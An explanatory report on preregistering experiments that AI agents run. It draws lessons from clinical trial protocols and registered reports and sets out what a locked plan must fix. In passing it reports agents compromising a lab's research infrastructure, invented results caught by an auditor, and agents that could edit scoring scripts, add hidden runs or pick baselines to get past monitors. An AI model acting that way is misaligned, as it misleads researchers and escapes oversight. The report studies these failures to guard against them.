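# Preregistration and locked specifications for AI-executed experiments

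## Fixing decisions before an experiment, and what changes when an AI runs it

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, with a date, before anyone can see the results. Medical researchers, psychologists and economists use it to guard against adjusting a study, knowingly or not, until it gives the answer they hoped for. AI systems now run experiments too, and they make many of the choices that a preregistration would settle. A locked specification applies the same idea to these experiments. It is a written plan that the AI running the experiment cannot change on its own.

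### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tells an AI agent to find out whether a new training method makes a language model more honest. (The example is an invention, and so are its numbers.) The instruction sounds complete, but the agent still has to pick a baseline, meaning the model with which it compares the newly trained one. It has to decide how to score honesty, which replies to exclude, and when it has done enough runs to stop. Say it puts 1,000 factual questions to each model and sorts the replies:

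| Model | True | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Copy with ordinary further training | 640 | 240 | 120 |
| Copy with honesty training, first run | 560 | 200 | 240 |
| Copy with honesty training, average of five runs | 550 | 230 | 220 |

One agent compares the honesty-trained copy with the original, since the original is the model the researcher wants to improve. It excludes questions that a model declined, reasoning that a model that admits ignorance has not lied. It stops after the first run because the difference already looks large. Among the answers given, the share that are false falls from 33% to 26%, and the agent reports that the method works.

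A second agent reasons that any further training changes a model, so the fair baseline is a copy that had the same amount of ordinary training. It scores the share of all 1,000 questions that a model answers truthfully, because it considers dodging an answerable question dishonest. It also trains five copies from different seeds (the numbers that fix the random part of a run), in case the first copy's result was due to chance. Truthful answers fall from 64% to 55%, and the agent reports that the method does harm.

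Both agents could defend every step to a colleague. The scoring rule alone is enough to make their conclusions differ. With the original as baseline and only the first run, false answers drop, but truthful answers also drop, from 60% to 56%. The other choices affect the result too. Under the first agent's scoring, switching to the second agent's baseline shrinks the gain to one percentage point. Also averaging over five runs turns it into a loss, with 29% false answers against the baseline's 27%. If the unanswered questions are then put back into the total, it becomes a small gain again, 23% against 24%.

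Real experiments behave in much the same way. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull a later estimate towards it. The 2,430 versions of the test differed in the model family, the standing instructions to the model, the size and delivery of the anchor, the content of the questions and the handling of outliers. Results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, depending on the version. A researcher could also have picked three models that happened to agree and presented their agreement as a sign of robustness. The spread measures how far the choice of version can change the result, but not how often researchers search for a version that gives the result they want.

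### The vocabulary, and where preregistration came from

Social scientists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the open choices in a study that people could defensibly make in different ways, any of which could change the result. Ten such choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible versions of the study.

P-hacking means trying several analyses or runs and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of seeing data at least this extreme if there were no real effect, which many journals have used to decide whether a finding counts. An agent that ran every comparison in the table above and reported only the fall from 33% to 26% would be p-hacking. The same problem can arise when a researcher runs just one analysis but picks it after looking at the data, which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described as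 a "garden of forking paths". The researcher would have picked a different analysis if the data had come out differently, and reporting only the one that was run hides those alternatives.

Hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come before them. In the example, the number of unanswered questions more than doubles under honesty training. An agent might notice this and write the study up as a test of whether the method makes models more cautious. The observation may still be useful as exploratory research, which looks for claims worth testing. Confirmatory research tests a claim fixed beforehand, and the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also serve as an independent test of it. Preregistration lets readers tell which kind of research they are reading.

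Medicine adopted the practice first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of trials, opened in 2000. A larger push came in 2004, when the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials from the following year. Psychologists followed after many published findings failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group that repeated published psychology experiments, reported statistically significant results in 36% of its repeats, against 97% of the originals, and effects about half the size. Social scientists now file plans on public sites such as OSF Registries, which holds more than 100,000, according to Vaccaro. Some journals go further and offer registered reports, for which reviewers assess and provisionally accept a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. Early comparisons suggest that preregistered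 studies find smaller effects and more null results than other studies.

### Agents, and how much research they now carry out

An agent is an AI model that plans, writes and runs code, and acts on the results over many steps. While a chatbot answers questions, an agent can also manage files and complete tasks that span several applications, according to Anthropic's policy paper *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and repeats the cycle until the work ends. Because the harness runs the commands, it also limits what the agent can access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has read-only access by default. It can freely read the files in its working directory but needs a person's approval before it modifies code or systems.

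OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better delegation could account for part of the rise since March.

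According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four simultaneous agents. Running time measures activity and is weak evidence of quality, and researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment. Anthropic instead measures the share of work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does the bulk of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

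People still make the larger decisions. The September 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that staff still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. But agents increasingly build, run and analyse experiments. Baselines, scoring rules, exclusions and stopping points belong to those stages, so an agent can make most of the choices that determine the result even when a person chose the research question.

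### What differs from a human team

Cost is the most obvious difference. Experiments on human volunteers offer many open choices, but recruiting and paying people, and getting ethical approval, make it expensive to try them all. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to choose. Vaccaro points out that experiments on AI agents have many open choices, and that each further attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. In 2023, by contrast, the economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone who distrusts the result can run it again. Vaccaro answers that published code lets others repeat the version of the experiment the researcher reported but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones, and that reviewers on a deadline seldom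 look for them. That seems right, though further attempts are not always so cheap when the experiment involves training a model. In the honesty example, four more training runs would take substantial computing time. Rescoring the replies under another rule would take almost none, and rescoring reversed the answer most easily.

Nobody reads most of what agents do. When agents do 5.7 workdays of work per researcher per day, a researcher could not follow it all closely even by doing nothing else. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that, among 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, only about a third of requests in the execution stage of research were followed by a request for clarification, checks or revisions, though a scientist may read an answer and have nothing to add. Asking for approval at every step does not solve the problem, because users sometimes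 tune out the repeated prompts. Anthropic responded by adding a Plan Mode to Claude Code, in which the agent sets out its whole plan and the user edits and approves it before the agent carries it out. This puts human review before execution, as a preregistration would. Whether the plan then binds the agent depends on the harness.

An agent is easier to control than a human scientist, who can sign a plan and still open the data early. Software can withhold the data file from an agent or halt the agent. But being able to stop an agent doesn't guarantee that it was securely confined in the first place. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The shutdown sharply reduced computing for one major kind of training while teams reconfigured their work.

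Harnesses can also record every command, which is far more reliable than human memory. Vaccaro's preregistration template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a design, and readers have to trust the answer. With an agent, a complete log would supply the count. Logs on this scale already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how companies oversee their agents, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's own figures. The company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before they ran. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. The blocking monitor looks for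 dangerous actions, not convenient choices of baseline, so such a choice could go unnoticed even in a complete log.

### The AI as experimenter and the AI as subject

Vaccaro writes about behavioural experiments in which AI models take the place of the volunteers and human researchers make the choices. This report is about AI that runs the experiment, whatever the experiment studies. The honesty example involves both, since an agent tests a model, but an agent that screened battery materials would face the same choices of comparison, score and stopping point. Much of Vaccaro's list of open choices therefore still applies when an AI runs the experiment, but the means of holding people to their plans apply less well. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun, though Vaccaro concedes that a signature cannot guarantee compliance and only makes noncompliance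 more damaging to a researcher's reputation. An agent has no career to damage, so it needs some other means of being held to its plan.

### Four conditions

For a plan fixed in advance to keep the decisive choices with people, four things have to be true of it.

1. The plan covers the choices that could change the answer. "Test whether the method improves honesty" covers none of the four in the example, and a plan that named the baseline but left the scoring open would still have allowed both conclusions.

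2. Something enforces it. An agent that can edit the scoring script, or quietly run a sixth seed, has received advice.

3. It predates the results, and outsiders can check that it does. Cheap runs make this harder than it sounds, because an agent could try fifty versions in an afternoon and then file a tidy plan for the one that worked.

4. Only people can reopen it. Plans do turn out to be wrong: the question set may contain errors, or a training run may crash halfway. If the agent can decide for itself that the circumstances justify a new baseline, the choice of baseline is back where it started.

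## What clinical trials and registered reports fix in advance, and how well it works

Human researchers have tried to meet these four conditions for decades, and medicine has gone furthest. A drug trial produces thousands of measurements, and a doctor or company who searched them could usually find some comparison that favours the drug. Regulators, ethics committees and journals therefore expect a protocol, written before the first patient joins, that describes the whole trial. Registered reports, which spread from psychology, also commit the journal to publishing the study before the results are known. Researchers have since compared thousands of published studies with their plans, which provides a good deal of evidence on how well these practices work.

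### What a trial protocol contains

*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should cover for a randomised trial, in which patients are assigned to treatments by chance. Chan and colleagues surveyed 317 people, mostly statisticians, trial investigators and other specialists, and settled the list with 30 experts. The list sets a standard only for how a trial is described. They point out that the protocol of a badly designed trial could satisfy every item by fully describing the trial's flaws.

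In an imaginary trial of a new tablet for high blood pressure, half the patients receive the new tablet and half an older one. The protocol has to name a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the new tablet is better. "Blood pressure" would be too vague. Chan and colleagues ask for the exact variable, how it will be expressed, how patients' values will be combined and when it will be measured. An adequate answer would be the average change in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) from the start of the trial to week 12. If the company could choose afterwards between the higher and lower readings, between the change and the final value, between an average and the share of patients who reach a target, and among four clinic visits, it would have 32 possible primary outcomes. Everything else the trial measures is a secondary outcome, and success on one of those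 does not make up for failure on the primary outcome.

Even an exact outcome can leave the question unclear, because some patients stop taking their tablets and others add a second drug. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree common rules, adopted a guideline on this problem, ICH E9(R1). Under the guideline, a trial must define its estimand, an exact statement of the quantity it aims to estimate. An estimand has five parts:

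- the treatments under comparison
- the population of patients
- the variable for each patient
- the handling of events such as stopping treatment
- the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages

Suppose the new tablet lowers blood pressure by 10 points more than the old one in patients who keep taking it. A fifth of patients stop because of dizziness and end up no better off than on the old tablet. The average benefit is 8 points across all patients, whatever they took. It would be 10 points if every patient kept taking the tablet, assuming it would have worked equally well in those who stopped. A doctor deciding what to prescribe probably wants the first figure, while a pharmacologist studying how the drug acts may want the second. Since both are legitimate, the investigators have to choose before they know which one looks better. The two agents in the honesty example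 similarly disagreed about how to treat questions that a model declined to answer.

The protocol also fixes the number of patients. For a difference between two averages, the standard calculation is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when the treatments are equally good, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If σ is 15 points and δ is 5, each group needs 142 patients. Halving δ to 2.5 raises that to about 565. Chan and colleagues ask for all the assumptions behind the calculation, so that a reader can tell whether the investigators chose a realistic δ or one that suited their budget. Fixing the number in advance also stops investigators from recruiting until the results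 happen to look good.

A separate statistical analysis plan usually gives the details of the calculations, including the tests, which patients each test covers, how missing data will be handled and any additional analyses. Statisticians may finish this plan after patients have joined, as long as the trial is still blinded, meaning that they cannot tell which patients received which treatment. The older guideline ICH E9, from 1998, requires them to finalise the plan before anyone breaks the blind and to record both dates. In practice, the statistician and the lead investigator usually sign it. Because of the blinding, the plan can be finished quite late and still be independent of the results.

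Finally, the investigators enter the trial in a public register, with its primary outcomes and planned size. The 2025 checklist adds the date of registration, and readers must also be told where the protocol and the analysis plan are available.

### Who holds which decision

Much of the protocol is about people. Chan and colleagues ask investigators to state what authority the sponsor and funders have over the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial, and what each committee is responsible for. The arrangements vary, but in a large trial they typically look like this:

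| Decision | Who usually makes it | Details the protocol must include |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments, primary outcome and size of the trial | Sponsor and lead investigators, with a statistician; an ethics committee approves the protocol | Reason for the comparison treatment; assumptions behind the sample size |
| Which patient gets which treatment | Chance, through a random sequence hidden from the staff who enrol patients | Who generates the sequence, and how it stays hidden |
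| Whether an unclear case counts as, say, a heart attack | A committee of specialists, usually blinded | The committee's members and responsibilities |
| How to analyse the data | The statistician, in a plan that is final before unblinding | Methods, patients in each analysis, missing data |
| Whether to reveal one patient's treatment early | The doctor in charge, usually in an emergency | Permitted circumstances and procedure |
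| Whether to end the trial early | The data monitoring committee recommends; the sponsor or a steering committee decides | Who sees the interim results, and who makes the final decision |

The data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians, ideally with no stake in the outcome. Its members can see the accumulating results by treatment group while the investigators remain blinded, and they follow stopping guidelines that the protocol sets in advance. Chan and colleagues require the protocol to state whether the committee is independent of the sponsor and funder, or to explain why the trial needs no committee.

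Dividing the work this way keeps the people who most want a particular result from controlling all the steps that could produce it. The company may choose the primary outcome, but neither it nor the doctor who judges unclear cases knows who is taking its tablet. An AI agent that designs, runs and analyses an experiment may hold nearly every role in the table at once.

### A registered report, step by step

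With ordinary preregistration, journals can still prefer positive results, so authors still have a strong reason to produce them. In a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish the study before there are any results.

In a registered report, the authors submit the introduction, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers consider whether the question matters and whether the design could answer it. They may ask for a larger sample, another control group or a different analysis, changes the authors can still make at this stage but seldom can once the study is finished. The editor then rejects the plan or accepts it in principle, which means the journal will publish the article whatever the results, provided the authors carry out the study as described.

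The authors then collect and analyse the data, and submit the complete article for a second review. This time reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the data support the conclusions. They can't reject the article because the result is disappointing, or because they now think the hypothesis was uninteresting. The authors may also report unplanned analyses if they label them exploratory.

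Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, describe two journals' experiments with results-free review. *Comparative Political Studies* tried it for a special issue in 2016. Authors generally liked the process, but the editors decided that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits and did not adopt it for the whole journal. A pilot at the *Journal of Development Economics* went better, though its organisers reported that reviewers found it hard to judge a submission without seeing the findings.

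### Do the results change?

If researchers used to pick favourable outcomes after seeing their data, positive results should become rarer once they have to commit to an outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

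Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as primary, they could have claimed success in nearly half the trials, not far from the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had not identified a primary outcome.

Other things besides registration also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss the explanation that later trials faced tougher comparisons, because about the same share used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They did not claim to have shown that registration caused the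 decline.

The trial dates are a further reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their investigators cannot have registered there before starting. Registration may have restricted what they reported, but it came too late to fix their plans at the outset. Low success rates are also common among very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, the earlier trials' 57% looks at least as unusual as the later trials' 8%.

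*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 ordinary articles from the same period. The data supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. A 96% success rate is hard to believe, because psychologists would have to be almost always right and almost never run a study too small to show it. But the two groups probably differed in more than format. Many early registered reports repeated older studies, often ones that other researchers already doubted, and authors who expect a null result have more reason to want a guarantee of publication. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible factor in the gap.

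Plain preregistration looks much less effective. Another team matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 related studies from the same years. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies found somewhat smaller effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did have larger samples (a median of 216 against 116), and more of them justified the sample size with a calculation (55% against 23%). The psychologist Luke Conway has used this comparison as evidence against preregistration, most recently in *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (2026).

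The comparison could hide a real difference because the team counted results differently in the two groups. In the preregistered papers, it counted results that matched a planned hypothesis. In the others, it counted nearly every result, including minor ones, which probably lowered their share of positives. The contrast with registered reports still makes sense, because plain preregistration doesn't stop journals from rejecting null results or require anyone outside the research team to examine the plan.

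### Why nearly all of this is correlational

Researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful anyway. Comparing a researcher's preregistered work with their other work does not solve this problem, as Ofosu and Posner note, because researchers also choose which of their projects to preregister. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure how far a study strayed from its plan if it never had one.

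A small comparison of animal studies, a field in which preregistration is still uncommon, shows how hard it is to remove these differences by matching. The team scored the reporting quality of 22 preregistered papers and two control groups that were not preregistered, 13 papers by the same authors and 20 from the same journals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the preregistered papers averaged 0.79, the same-author papers 0.64 and the same-journal papers 0.59. A team member, who also speaks for one of the two registries whose papers the team scored, said in Ellipse, a publication of the Barcelona Biomedical Research Park, that the scoring was blind. Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, objected to the study's title. They argued that teams that volunteer to preregister may already have better habits, and that neither control group fully accounts for the type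 of study, the journal's policies or improvements over time. The same objection applies to most of the evidence above.

Few scientists would let a lottery decide whether they preregister, which makes it hard to measure the effect of preregistration by random assignment. Such an experiment is much easier with AI agents. A laboratory could give several hundred runs of an agent the same research question, lock the plan for a random half, and compare both groups' conclusions with an answer it already knows.

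### How often studies depart from their plans

The evidence on departures from the plan is firmer, because it requires only comparing the plan with the published paper. The first check is whether the plan was registered before the trial began. Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder (2015), in *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*, examined five psychiatry journals that required this. Almost half of the 181 trials subject to the rule broke it, with 21 not registered at all and 61 registered late, 30 of them by a year or more.

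Many investigators who have a plan report something different from it. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review by the TARG Meta-Research Group, combined 89 articles that had compared studies with their plans, nearly all in medicine. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, such as leaving it out, demoting it to a secondary outcome or measuring it at a different time. For secondary outcomes, the range is 50% to 75%. Rates varied so much between articles that the rate for primary outcomes in a new article could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 68%.

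A discrepancy does little harm if the authors disclose it, because readers can then judge the reasons, but most authors do not. The TARG group estimated that only 4% to 19% of studies with an outcome discrepancy disclosed it. It is less clear whether the other authors were hiding manipulation. Between 49% and 66% of the discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result, and studies with discrepancies were no more likely than others to report a significant result. Carelessness probably explains much of the problem, and p-hacking some of the rest.

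Trials in leading medical journals also change their outcomes without saying so. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five such journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They counted declared changes as correct reporting, so their figures measure only silent changes. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. Altogether, 58 trials (87%) broke the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorsed, some of them only in their secondary or additional outcomes. Thirteen trials did not report a planned primary outcome at all.

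Economists and political scientists behave similarly. Ofosu and Posner compared 93 plans from 2011 to 2016 with the resulting papers. They found that 39% of the papers left out at least one of the primary hypotheses, and another 18% tested new hypotheses, usually without identifying them as new. Fourteen papers changed the statistical model, and only one of them mentioned the change. The preregistered animal studies also contained undisclosed departures, and Mody and colleagues noted that the authors had justified only 3.4% of their deviations.

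These figures give a baseline for agents, which might do better or worse. Trained scientists often departed from their published plans and seldom admitted it, even though readers could look the plans up.

### What seems to make a plan work

Of the features of preregistration, a detailed plan has the most direct evidence behind it. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 economics articles on randomised trials. By convention, a statistic above 1.96 counts as significant. If researchers adjust their analyses to get past 1.96, there will be too many results just above it and too few just below, so Brodeur and colleagues compared the numbers on either side. Preregistration alone made no detectable difference. Among preregistered trials, however, the share of results near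 1.96 that fell above it was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a full analysis plan than for those without one.

Publication bias also differed in the same direction. In preregistered trials without a full plan, a significant result was about 2.1 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. In trials with a full plan, the ratio was about 1.4. This too is a correlation, since economists who write a full plan may already be more scrupulous. The measure was also crude, because it counted any planning document that researchers had uploaded before the trial ended. But the difference is what one would expect if registration alone leaves researchers too much freedom.

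Many plans leave a lot of freedom even when they look complete. Ofosu and Posner applied a simple test to 195 of them: could two programmers, working separately from the plan, construct the same main variables without asking any questions? The main outcome passed in 77% of plans. Other parts were much weaker:

| Part of the analysis | Share of plans that specified it |
|---|---|
| Exact statistical model | 68% |
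| Treatment of missing data or participants who dropped out | 25% |
| Treatment of outliers (extreme values) | 8% |

Three in ten plans listed more than 20 hypotheses, which let the authors choose among them afterwards. The plan for an AI-run experiment would need to be at least precise enough to pass the two-programmer test, which is easy to apply literally by giving the plan to two separate agents and comparing their code.

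Outside review before the data arrive is probably the next most valuable feature, though the evidence is indirect. It comes largely from comparing registered reports with plain preregistration in psychology, and registered reports combine criticism of the plan with a guarantee of publication. These figures can't show how much each contributes, so an AI-run experiment would have to copy both. Someone other than the agent should examine the plan while it can still change. The person or automatic scoring system that evaluates the agent's work in training or elsewhere should give as much credit for a sound null result as for a positive one. Otherwise the agent has the same reason to find something that a scientist has when journals prefer positive results.

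Review also improves plans, regardless of anyone's honesty. Eight in ten of the researchers Ofosu and Posner surveyed said that drafting a plan had led them to refine their procedures or analysis, and 65% said it had brought them useful feedback they would not otherwise have received.

Somebody also has to compare the plan with what the researchers did, and with human researchers this rarely happens. Only 39% of Ofosu and Posner's respondents said that a journal's reviewer had ever mentioned their plan. The TARG group describes one trial in which journals sent reviewers the details of a study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* reports a feasibility study of a more demanding approach, in which a reviewer is assigned specifically to compare the paper with its registration. This kind of comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours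 for each trial, partly because they had to search long papers for outcomes under unfamiliar names. If an agent runs the experiment, a program could compare the log of every command with the plan, and people would only have to read the mismatches.

Someone must then act on the mismatches. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 misreported trials. The five journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the journals rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. To avoid such disputes, a laboratory that runs experiments with AI could decide beforehand that a result obtained through an undeclared departure from the plan does not count as a test of the hypothesis. It could also have a person, rather than the agent, apply this rule.

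## What a specification for an AI agent has to fix

A plan that specifies the question exactly can still leave open analysis choices that change the answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand. One task asked whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and the estimand was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. The agents still had to decide how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which statistical model to use and which other variables to adjust for. They completed 4,946 runs on three datasets, and an AI auditor rejected a third of these for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis and, on a question about television news and political views, about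 the direction of the effect.

Bertran and colleagues deliberately created some of this disagreement by using four different models and telling some agents which result to favour. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when agents were told to hunt for support than when they were told to be sceptical. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

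Agents' results varied less when the plan was more detailed. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analysed the red-card data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate. They tested one method on one dataset, so the result shows that a detailed plan can work, but not how much detail is usually enough.

### Vaccaro's catalogue and template

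Vaccaro's catalogue of 31 open choices, in seven groups, is a good starting list of what else to fix. After seeing the first results, a researcher can switch to another version of a model. A researcher can also reword a prompt until the expected answer appears, adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, or redesign the task after a disappointing outcome. The template therefore calls for exact entries: a dated model version such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", the full text of every prompt, and limits on tokens and retries. If another model scores the replies, the researcher also records its version and instructions. A design may adapt to early results, but only by a rule written beforehand, such as lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

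Vaccaro designed the template for experiments on AI, but its fields for outcomes, exclusions, statistical tests and reporting need almost no change for experiments that an AI runs. The fields for models and prompts also carry over, but when an agent tests another model, the plan has to identify both the agent and the model it tests. The agent's version matters because different models tend to choose different methods. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents, running on two Claude models, analyse the same stock-market data. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents on one model chose one type of statistic, and every agent on the other model chose a different type.

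The specification for an experiment that trains models needs to cover how hard to tune a baseline, how to divide the data between training and testing, how many copies of a model to train, and what should halt the run. Vaccaro's catalogue has no entries for these.

### The question and the measurement

The hypothesis needs a direction and a minimum effect. Without a minimum, an agent can present any improvement as a success. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) asked a model to write faster programs for graphics chips and specified before the run that the median program had to be at least 1.2 times as fast as the standard version. It was 1.0001 times as fast, and Chen recorded a failure. Twelve of the 51 correct programs reached 1.2, so without the minimum it would have been easy to write a favourable report about those twelve.

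The specification also has to define the estimand precisely. "The effect of the method" could mean its effect in an average training run or in the best of five, with the published settings or after tuning. The best run is never worse than the average, so an agent that can choose between them after the runs can make the method look better without improving it.

The specification has to fix the primary metric, the equivalent of a trial's primary outcome, because even a familiar term can be measured in several ways. Gao and Xiao asked their agents whether trading volume had grown. Those that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates.

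Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, is even harder to define. *PARROT* (2025) describes a benchmark with separate tests for, among other things, taking the user's side and mirroring the user's views. Scores on these tests correlate only weakly (below 0.3), so a method could easily succeed on one and fail on another. A metric can also count good behaviour as bad. *FIGS* (2026) applied one benchmark's measure to a set of test conversations and found that 14 of the 25 changes of position it counted as giving in were correct updates. An agent that trained a model to score well on such a measure might just make the model stubborn.

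A specification has to fix the exact prompts, because changing them can change what is measured. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Many such tests tell the model to reply with a single letter so that a program can score the answer. Moving this instruction from the objection to the original question raised the rate of giving in by 19 points in one model and lowered it by about 8 in another. The smaller shift could be due to chance, but the difference between the models was statistically significant.

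### The comparison

An agent can make almost any method look good by choosing a weak baseline. Chen's best program for one task was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search started from.

The plan also has to fix how much tuning the baseline gets. Tuning means trying different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. If an agent tries fifty settings for the new method and uses the defaults for the baseline, the comparison partly measures the agent's effort. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) found that some training algorithms overtake others as the number of attempts grows, so the winner depends on the budget. *TabBioMed* (2026) gave a range of models the same amount of time, but they got through different numbers of attempts because some take longer to train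 or fail more often. The plan should therefore state the number of attempts and the range of settings as well as the time. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, adapted each baseline's training schedule to the training time available and tried five learning rates, choosing between them on separate validation data.

The plan needs to assign separate data for training, for validation (choosing settings), and for a held-out test that the agent runs once, at the end. Otherwise the agent can tune on the test questions, and the final score will partly reflect how well it fitted those particular questions. Chen's protocol includes a retest on hidden tasks and rejects a program if its pass rate there is more than five points lower. For studies that use existing models, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for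 the Next LLM*, run the final test on the first eligible model released after the plan's date, which nobody could have tuned against.

Exclusion rules determine which data count. In the experiment on moving an instruction, Gupta and colleagues found a shift of 14.3 points across all 42 questions that one model had answered correctly, and 19.0 points across the 36 that both models had answered correctly. Both sets are defensible, so the plan has to specify one. Thomas and colleagues offer a template for handling faulty replies. It defines a valid reply, sets the number of retries, and states whether the researcher then drops the reply or fills in a value. It also sets the rate of invalid replies above which the researcher abandons the model.

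### How much to run

Training the same model twice with different seeds can give noticeably different results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed, and found that results varied between runs by about twice the usually reported error, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), scores on one language task had a variance of 18.2 across five seeds, a standard deviation of over four points. Scores can also vary without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on small sets of mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

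An agent that can choose the number of seeds can stop after a lucky run, or keep adding runs until the average looks right. The plan should list the seeds themselves, say 1 to 5, so that the agent can't replace a disappointing run unnoticed. Readers often can't check for this. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

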